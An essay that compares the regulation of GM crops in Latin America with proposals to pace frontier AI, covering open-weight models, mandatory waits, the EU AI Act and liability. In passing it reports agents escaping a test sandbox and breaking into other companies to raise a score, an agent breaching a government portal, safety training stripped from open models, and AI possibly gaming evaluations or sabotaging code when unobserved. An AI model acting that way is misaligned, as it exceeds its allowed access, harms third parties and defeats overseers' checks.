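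A clean safety record is weak evidence about rare disasters. If a worldwide disaster had a 9.5 percent chance of happening each year, there would still be a 5 percent chance of thirty years passing without one. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, thirty safe harvests therefore rule out only annual risks above about 9.5 percent. Confidence in GM food is much higher than this record alone would justify because scientists also know which protein each gene makes and can test it. By the same calculation, four years of widespread chatbot use without a disaster would rule out only annual risks above about 53 percent, and nobody can yet trace a model's behaviour to its parts as well as a geneticist can trace a Bt protein to its gene.

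Nuclear engineers face a similar problem. Chicago Policy Review's *AI mishaps are warning signs we can’t ignore* puts the risk of core damage at a reactor at less than 0.005 percent a year. Proving that from operating history alone would take about 60,000 years of reactor operation without core damage. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the ways components fail, but AI developers have no equivalent calculation.

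Opponents of precaution reasonably reply that false alarms can also kill people. The Daily Beast's *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It* claims that exaggerated fears of biotechnology worsened malnutrition in poor countries, "killing millions". The best-known example is Golden Rice, which scientists engineered to supply vitamin A. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that its delay had caused the loss of about 1.4 million life years in India over a decade, roughly equivalent to 20,000 children dying in infancy. That is a terrible loss, but far smaller than millions of deaths. Any calculation about AI should weigh the possible harm from delay against the possible catastrophe.

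Past fears that did not come true are a good reason to ask anyone who predicts disaster for a mechanism and a way to test it, but they don't show that the prediction is false.

### Growing seasons and doubling times

AI changes much faster than crops do. A model's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow tenfold between one soybean harvest and the next, and nearly fivefold in the eight months an Argentine crop approval took under the 2025 rules. Europe's new law on edited plants, by contrast, was the most radical change to its GM rules in three decades, according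 to Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026).

The speed of AI development favours precaution in one respect, because a regulator who waits for the kind of evidence that exists on GM crops will be judging models that are no longer in use. It also makes a short wait more useful, since a laboratory can run thousands of tests on a model in a day, while an ecologist gets one growing season a year. If laboratories did this testing during a pause of a few months, they could learn more about a model than Brazil learned about its soybean in six years.

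### Seeds and open-weight models

An open-weight model is the closest thing in AI to a modified gene that has spread into Mexico's native maize. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can download in a little over two hours. If the developer later finds a dangerous ability and deletes the file, the copies remain. Brazil's smuggled soybeans multiplied about fortyfold a year, which gave inspectors a season or two to act, but regulators would have almost no time to act after a model is published.

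Users can also modify the models they download. Simon Lermen and colleagues reported in 2023 that they had removed most of the safety training from Meta's open-weight Llama 2 models for less than $200 a model. Sokhansanj (2025) argues in *AI Goes Off the Grid* that governments must rethink how they regulate AI that runs on people's own machines. Rules that depend on a company monitoring its customers cannot work if the company has no access to the models those customers run.

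Encryption is a precedent for restricting a technology after its method has been published. *Restricting dangerous research* describes the American government's near-monopoly on advanced civilian cryptography before researchers published the RSA algorithm in 1978. In the 1990s the government was still forcing companies to weaken the software they exported, which cost them business.

AI models differ from GM seeds in two ways. Pollen spreads a gene without anyone's decision, but a person has to choose to publish a model's weights, so a rule can apply at that moment. A Bt gene also goes on killing caterpillars until they become resistant, while most people abandon an old model within a year or two. But if a model can help someone make a weapon, it can still do so after a better model appears.

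If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can withdraw it within hours, faster than anyone could recall a crop, though it cannot undo what users have already done with it. Early release makes most sense in this case, because someone can notice harm and stop it. The same model can therefore deserve a permissive rule while its developer hosts it and a precautionary one before the developer publishes the weights.

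### An event and a general system

A regulator who approves a GM crop knows what it is for. Bt maize, which is engineered to resist insects, will not later turn out to tolerate the herbicide glyphosate. But developers and users keep finding new abilities in an AI model after release, by writing better prompts, connecting it to other software or training it further. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) cites this generality and adaptability as a reason why generative AI is a poor target for regulation, and adds that effective evaluations are hard to design.

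Reviewers could compare a GM soybean with ordinary soybeans that people had eaten for generations, but a new AI model has no such conventional counterpart. The closest equivalent is last year's model, which people have used for only a year. This difference favours precaution, and it makes a single approval before release much less informative for an AI model than for a crop.

*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) adds that AI "can misuse itself", a danger that no crop poses. Weeds evolve resistance to a herbicide, but they don't recognise a regulator's test and behave differently during it, as a capable AI agent might.

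### Harm that has already happened

In the best-known early incident with GM food, an American campaign group found StarLink maize in taco shells in 2000. Regulators had approved StarLink, a Bt maize, only as animal feed. Health officials tested blood from 17 people who reported reactions and found no sign of allergy to its Bt protein. So four years after large-scale planting began, there was still no confirmed case of GM food harming someone who ate it.

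AI already has confirmed incidents. *Fortune*'s *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents. OpenAI chose which cases to publish, so the true number is probably higher. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident completely unacceptable.

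These cases support restrictions on agents because they show agents exceeding their instructions. They are weak evidence that agents could cause a catastrophe, since the known damage was small. They also give regulators a record of particular events to investigate, which Brazil lacked for glyphosate in its rivers.

### Rivals and benefits

Governments cared less about winning a race in GM crops than they do in AI. According to *Crop biotechnology opponents are losing their war against genetic engineering* (2024), published by the Genetic Literacy Project, which supports the technology, China embraced GM crops in 1993, then let production stall for decades in the face of public opposition. It lost little by waiting, because it could buy GM soybeans from Brazil, Argentina and the United States. In AI, Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*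 (2025) predicts that the race between the United States and China will intensify. A government that thinks it is in a race will be reluctant to restrain its own companies. Rivalry may now be reaching biotechnology too. Testbiotech (2026), a German group critical of genetic engineering, fears that states will accept the risks of releasing engineered organisms in order to win.

Rivalry increases what a country loses by restraining itself alone, and makes that restraint less effective. Mexico's planting ban protects Mexican maize fairly well, because the harm it guards against comes mostly from seed planted in Mexico. If Mexico banned the training of powerful AI models, Mexicans would be just as exposed to a model trained in California. The possible harm to everyone gives governments a reason to act together, but each has a reason not to go first because of what it would lose.

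The benefits of AI are probably much larger than those of GM crops, and users can see them. The Sentience Institute, an American research group, notes in its history of GM food that people often judged it by whether they found it acceptable rather than by its risk. They preferred medical biotechnology because they could see what it did for patients. Large benefits make a broad ban on AI hard to justify, and Stephen Gardiner's condition that the gains matter little would not be met. But delaying the next model leaves people with all the models they already use, so they lose only what the new model would have added in the meantime. That loss could still be large if the new model speeds up medical research.

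The table sorts the lessons from the crops by how well they survive these differences.

| Lesson from the crops | Does it transfer to AI? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The loudest fear may not be the real danger | Yes | Regulators of both tend to test what is easiest to test |
| Delay is worthwhile only if people learn from it | Yes | The reasoning does not depend on the technology |
| A rule works best before the product spreads | Yes, especially for open-weight models | Copies outlast any later ban |
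| Reviewers can judge a product once, before release | With changes | Users find new abilities after release, so testing has to continue |
| Governments can regulate uses and leave the technique alone | With changes | This suits hiring or lending, but not an ability that is dangerous in any sector |
| Release is safer if someone can recall the product | With changes | It is true of hosted models and false of published weights |
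| Thirty years without illness from the food are reassuring | No | AI has a shorter record, a less understood mechanism and a worse possible outcome |
| A conventional counterpart provides a standard of safety | No | No older product resembles a general-purpose model closely enough |
| One country can protect itself by refusing | Mostly no | Harm from a model can start in another country |

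## What the record implies for AI rules

In the second half of 2026, companies that build frontier AI began asking governments to slow them down. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,324 signatures when Willison (2026) wrote about it on 2 August. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development.

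In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for slower progress. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, outlined a federal law. Companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit to testing and audits, and give outside evaluators the same access as employees. They would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or release. Also on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay.

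The history of GM crops in Argentina, Brazil and Mexico supports five arguments about rules like these, but it also supports some objections from the rules' critics.

### Rules that people can ignore

A restriction that officials cannot enforce gives no protection and weakens their authority. Brazil's court ban did not stop farmers from planting GM soybeans, and after three amnesties, unapproved GM maize was also on sale.

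Copying an AI model can be as easy as saving grain for seed. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, so anyone who can use the stronger model can reproduce part of it. In July 2026 Anthropic called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, Willison reports, but said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. By the Brazilian test that distinction is sensible, because distillers have to send their questions through the company's own servers, where staff can spot suspicious accounts, while nobody can monitor everyone who has downloaded a model.

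American officials accepted this limit in January 2025, when the Commerce Department required export licences for the weights of the most advanced closed models and exempted published ones. The next administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply. A restriction on release can work if it applies to the few developers able to train such a model, before they publish it. A ban on using a model that people already have would repeat Brazil's mistake.

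Opponents reply that American law can't bind a Chinese developer, so if a comparable model appears abroad, American companies lose customers and the public is no safer. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned about China when he opposed a moratorium in September (Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). The seed from Argentina is a fair precedent for this worry.

Still, a limit on release delays a danger until a foreign equivalent appears, and how useful the delay is depends on the danger. Programmers can repair a lot of software in a few months. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin 2026) reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Vaccines and stockpiles against an engineered virus take much longer, so a national limit would do little about that danger unless other governments joined. Brazil's ban was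 widely broken in one state, yet about seven-eighths of the national crop was still conventional after five seasons. Officials should promise only a delay, because a government that promises a barrier will look foolish when the first copy arrives.

### What a wait is for

Mexico has kept GM maize out of commercial fields for almost thirty years and has learned little from the delay. Trials became rare, and the government never ran comparable surveys of native maize from year to year.

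Amodei applies nearly the same test to AI. Amodei writes that when people proposed a pause in 2023, nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. Models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so studying them for those dangers was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can examine. Amodei now thinks an extra year or two, spent on making models behave as intended, could greatly reduce the risk.

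The proposed wait is narrower than a pause, because a company could keep testing a newly trained model but could not use it for research on its successor for 60 to 90 days. The wait is meant to stop models from improving models faster than people can check them. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days, which it calls an experiment.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait absurdly short. He compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when the only safe thing is to stop. Häggström assumes that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of ability. On that assumption, six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to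 12 to 18 months, which just reaches the "extra year or two" that Amodei says would matter. Even that overstates the delay, because a company could keep developing the next model with its older ones.

The larger weakness of a fixed wait is that it ends on a set date, whether or not anyone has learned anything. Mexico's court order against GM maize permits had the opposite fault, since no finding by a company could end it. Congress could avoid both faults by setting a minimum period and a short list of questions that outside evaluators must answer before it ends. The questions might include whether the model tampers with its own tests, and whether it sabotages research code when it seems to be unobserved. Anthropic has done something similar by postponing the training of its next generation of models by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It says it will wait longer if it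 is not satisfied by January, but it is judging its own progress.

"Pacing the Frontier" is stronger on this point than its modest wording suggests. It doesn't call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes. Its signatories say the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow all frontier AI development, and they want those tools built (Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the text). Brazil did this in the wrong order, because a judge imposed the ban when officials had no working way to find the seed.

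The 90-day wait is meant to show whether a company can trust one new model to help build another, and evaluators can learn a good deal about that in a laboratory. Tests in that period will not reveal harms that depend on how millions of people use a model, just as feeding trials did not reveal the later harms from growing GM soybeans. Resistant weeds took about a decade to appear, and economists took longer still to connect spraying with infant deaths downstream.

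### What a wait costs

Delay can also kill people, as Amodei argues even though he proposes it. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Cancer kills nearly 10 million people a year. If AI were going to end those deaths, and a 90-day wait postponed that by 90 days, a rough calculation gives about 2.4 million additional deaths. The real number would be far lower, since the wait would slow only one part of AI research and new drugs would still need years of trials. If AI added one percentage point a year to growth in a world economy of about $115 trillion, a 90-day delay would leave annual output roughly $280 billion lower than it would have been. The delay to Golden Rice suggests that the people harmed by caution may be poor and far from the debate.

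The same figures can support waiting. The 2.4 million deaths are 0.03 percent of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people. Even on the worst assumption about cures, a wait that lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.03 percentage points would save more lives on average than it lost. But nobody can measure a change that small, and the same arithmetic would justify waiting forever if the imagined disaster were large enough. Permissive critics are right to object to that. Their objection has less force against a short wait with a stated purpose, because in the July break-ins agents attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, and the testing should help to settle whether more capable agents would do much more.

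### Europe as the cautious buyer

The European Union affected which crops Argentine farmers could sow, even though it had no vote on them. A country with permissive rules can end up following the rules of a large enough export market.

The EU's AI Act can work the same way, because it applies to companies worldwide that place AI on the European market, as the law firm Cooley explains. The Act's latest amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed many of the rules for high-risk uses. The rules for AI in hiring, credit, education, policing and critical infrastructure now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to The National Law Review. Companies that build AI into regulated products such as medical devices have until 2028. The amendment also adds prohibitions and gives the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to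 Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The rules for general-purpose models, which matter most to frontier developers, took effect on schedule. Since 2 August Brussels has been able to demand access to frontier models, though Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that its evaluation unit has 36 staff. Brussels can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order a model off the European market. So the part of the Act that could influence American and Chinese developers is in force, while Europeans are still waiting for much of the protection against bad hiring or lending software. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues by contrast that the Act overregulates and that the amendment gained time without fixing the problem.

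An AI company can avoid European rules by not offering its product in Europe. Argentine crushers struggled to keep HB4 soybeans out of meal bound for Europe, but a software company can switch a product off country by country. In 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models, and its licence for the Llama 4 models withheld the image-reading versions from companies based in the EU. If other companies do the same, Europe will have fewer AI products and no influence over those sold elsewhere.

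Splitting a product by market works well for features but badly for training, because a company trains a frontier model once, at great expense. A European duty to assess the model's risks or guard its weights therefore concerns the same model that people use everywhere else. To avoid the duty, the company would have to keep that model out of the European market.

The more serious limit is that buyers mainly inspect what they buy. European regulators had little reason to study what soybeans did to Argentine fields. The AI Act likewise applies mainly to models on the market, so a model that a developer keeps for its own research may largely fall outside it. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. Europe can't regulate those models well from the outside. Amodei's proposal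 to require a risk assessment before internal use would cover them, but only a government with authority over the laboratory can enforce it.

### Approvals without an end date

Argentina's approvals never expire. Its reviewers examined the grain closely, but resistant weeds and the probable harm from spraying in neighbouring Brazil came from years of use. A regulator that never has to repeat its review can keep relying on it after changes in farming have made it out of date.

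For AI, looking again means reporting incidents and monitoring models after release, and some laws already require incident reports. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Amodei would add evaluators who work inside the company and can report incidents themselves, as bank supervisors do in some countries. Brazil's glyphosate records are missing because nobody was responsible for monitoring and reporting.

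For AI, the lesson has to change so that monitoring begins while the developer is still training and testing. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies during a test, before any release, whereas regulators of GM crops could reasonably treat a confined field trial as the safe stage.

Expiry dates on permits have drawbacks. Most AI models are obsolete within a year or two, long before a ten-year permit like the EU's for GM crops would expire. Renewals can also become paperwork that large companies handle easily. Many Bt crops have stayed effective for years, so fully reviewing every one would waste effort.

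Those are good reasons to tie reviews to events as well as dates. Rules could require a developer to reopen its assessment when it connects a model to new tools, when users discover a dangerous ability, or after a reportable incident. Argentina could have required a new review when researchers confirmed resistant johnsongrass. Later reviews do less for open-weight models, because withdrawing approval does not remove copies already downloaded, so the review before publication has to be stricter.

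### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to serve itself. He argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of audits and evaluators, especially if their product is a single family of models, but that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are adopting. In October he also objected to a draft bill by Anthropic that treated any model trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier AI. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

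Fixed costs support his argument. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.4 percent of a $5 billion budget and 40 percent of a $50 million one. Argentina's approvals fit this pattern, since multinationals dominated the GM events and small firms did better with gene-edited crops that avoided the full review.

The seed industry also has a history of asking for rules. In late 1986 Monsanto executives visited Vice President George Bush to ask for federal regulation of GM food because they thought official oversight would reassure the public, the *New York Times* reported in 2001. Critics see the same calculation in AI. *Scientific American* notes that Anthropic made an earlier call for a pause days after filing for a stock-market listing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that nothing about the AI race is inevitable but argues that the company winning it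 should not set the pace.

An exemption for smaller developers would answer much of the complaint about cost. It would also leave out small models that people can download and strip of their safeguards, which safety advocates have long worried about. Congress could reduce the problem by charging developers fees in proportion to their spending and using the fees to pay evaluators. That would also help with the second suspicion, since evaluators would not depend on the company they inspect. Argentina's advisory committee, which has members from industry, illustrates the risk of such dependence.

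As an alternative, Sacks told the companies to slow down by themselves, since they are the frontier, and to stop asking for an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He has a point, because both companies have already slowed a little alone. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped, and Anthropic accepted its six-week delay. But these delays lasted weeks, and by Amodei's account American companies in the race are rarely more than a few months apart. Lawmakers who led the writing of three state AI laws told the companies in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

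The other part is product liability, which makes a company pay for the harm its product causes. Sacks opposes an approval process that would replace it. On 9 December 2026 the EU will begin treating standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person won't have to prove negligence.

Liability has worked when the harm could be traced to a company. Syngenta had to compensate American farmers for the cargoes that China rejected, and no regulator had to foresee the loss. Liability would have done little for the families downstream of Brazil's soybean fields, who could not know that glyphosate might have caused a child's death, let alone which of thousands of farms had sprayed it. An AI catastrophe could also cost more than any company owns. Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability, and says that obeying the regulations should not shield a company from lawsuits.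 Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes that passage approvingly, though he thinks Anthropic's idea of good practice is "still woefully inadequate". Permissive and cautious critics are closer on liability than their language suggests.

### Limits that can move

Mexico tried to settle its maize policy first by decree and then by constitutional amendment. The two decrees on GM maize in food lasted only about four years in total. The constitutional ban is far more secure, but amending it to clarify its wording on gene-edited maize would require a two-thirds vote in Congress and approval by most state legislatures.

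American AI policy has so far suffered more from rules that are easy to reverse. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term. In June 2026 a single Commerce Department order made Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, for national security reasons that the Council on Foreign Relations describes as undefined. Customers whose businesses relied on those models had little chance to prepare.

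Europe's problem is closer to the constitutional one. The EU wrote a fixed date for its high-risk rules into law in 2024, and the amendment that moved the date took effect only six days before those rules would have applied. The AI Act's compute threshold is easier to change, because the Commission can do so without new legislation. California has a milder provision, under which a state agency will advise each year from 2027 on whether the law's definitions need updating. Sacks's complaint about a fixed compute threshold supports such clauses, since a threshold that covers only the largest companies today could cover start-ups in a few years.

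Altman and Brockman go further and make changing the limits over time their main principle. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The paper suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and setting the first threshold according to whether people can still monitor what models do.

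Making the limit depend on whether people can monitor models is better than setting a fixed number, because it makes the limit's purpose clear. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, observes that the proposal does not say where the first limit lies, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Argentina's HB4 wheat shows what can happen when no one is assigned to check compliance. The ministry made sale conditional on Brazil's approval, then decided for itself that the condition no longer prevented sale.

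An adjustable rule also invites lobbying each time it is revised, and companies will press for looser limits more steadily than the public does for tighter ones. A constitutional ban at least protects a policy from that pressure. Legislators can get some of the same protection by passing a statute that specifies the rule's purpose, who inspects and what standard of evidence applies, while letting the agency set the numerical limits. The agency should be able to tighten limits as readily as it loosens them, for example if new models become harder to monitor.

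The remaining difficulty is that governments act slowly. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. An agency will sometimes miss its review date, so the statute has to specify what happens then. If a missed review lets a limit lapse, companies gain from every delay, much as Brazilian farmers gained each time the government had no alternative ready at sowing. Keeping the old limit until the agency has examined the evidence gives companies a reason to supply that evidence on time.
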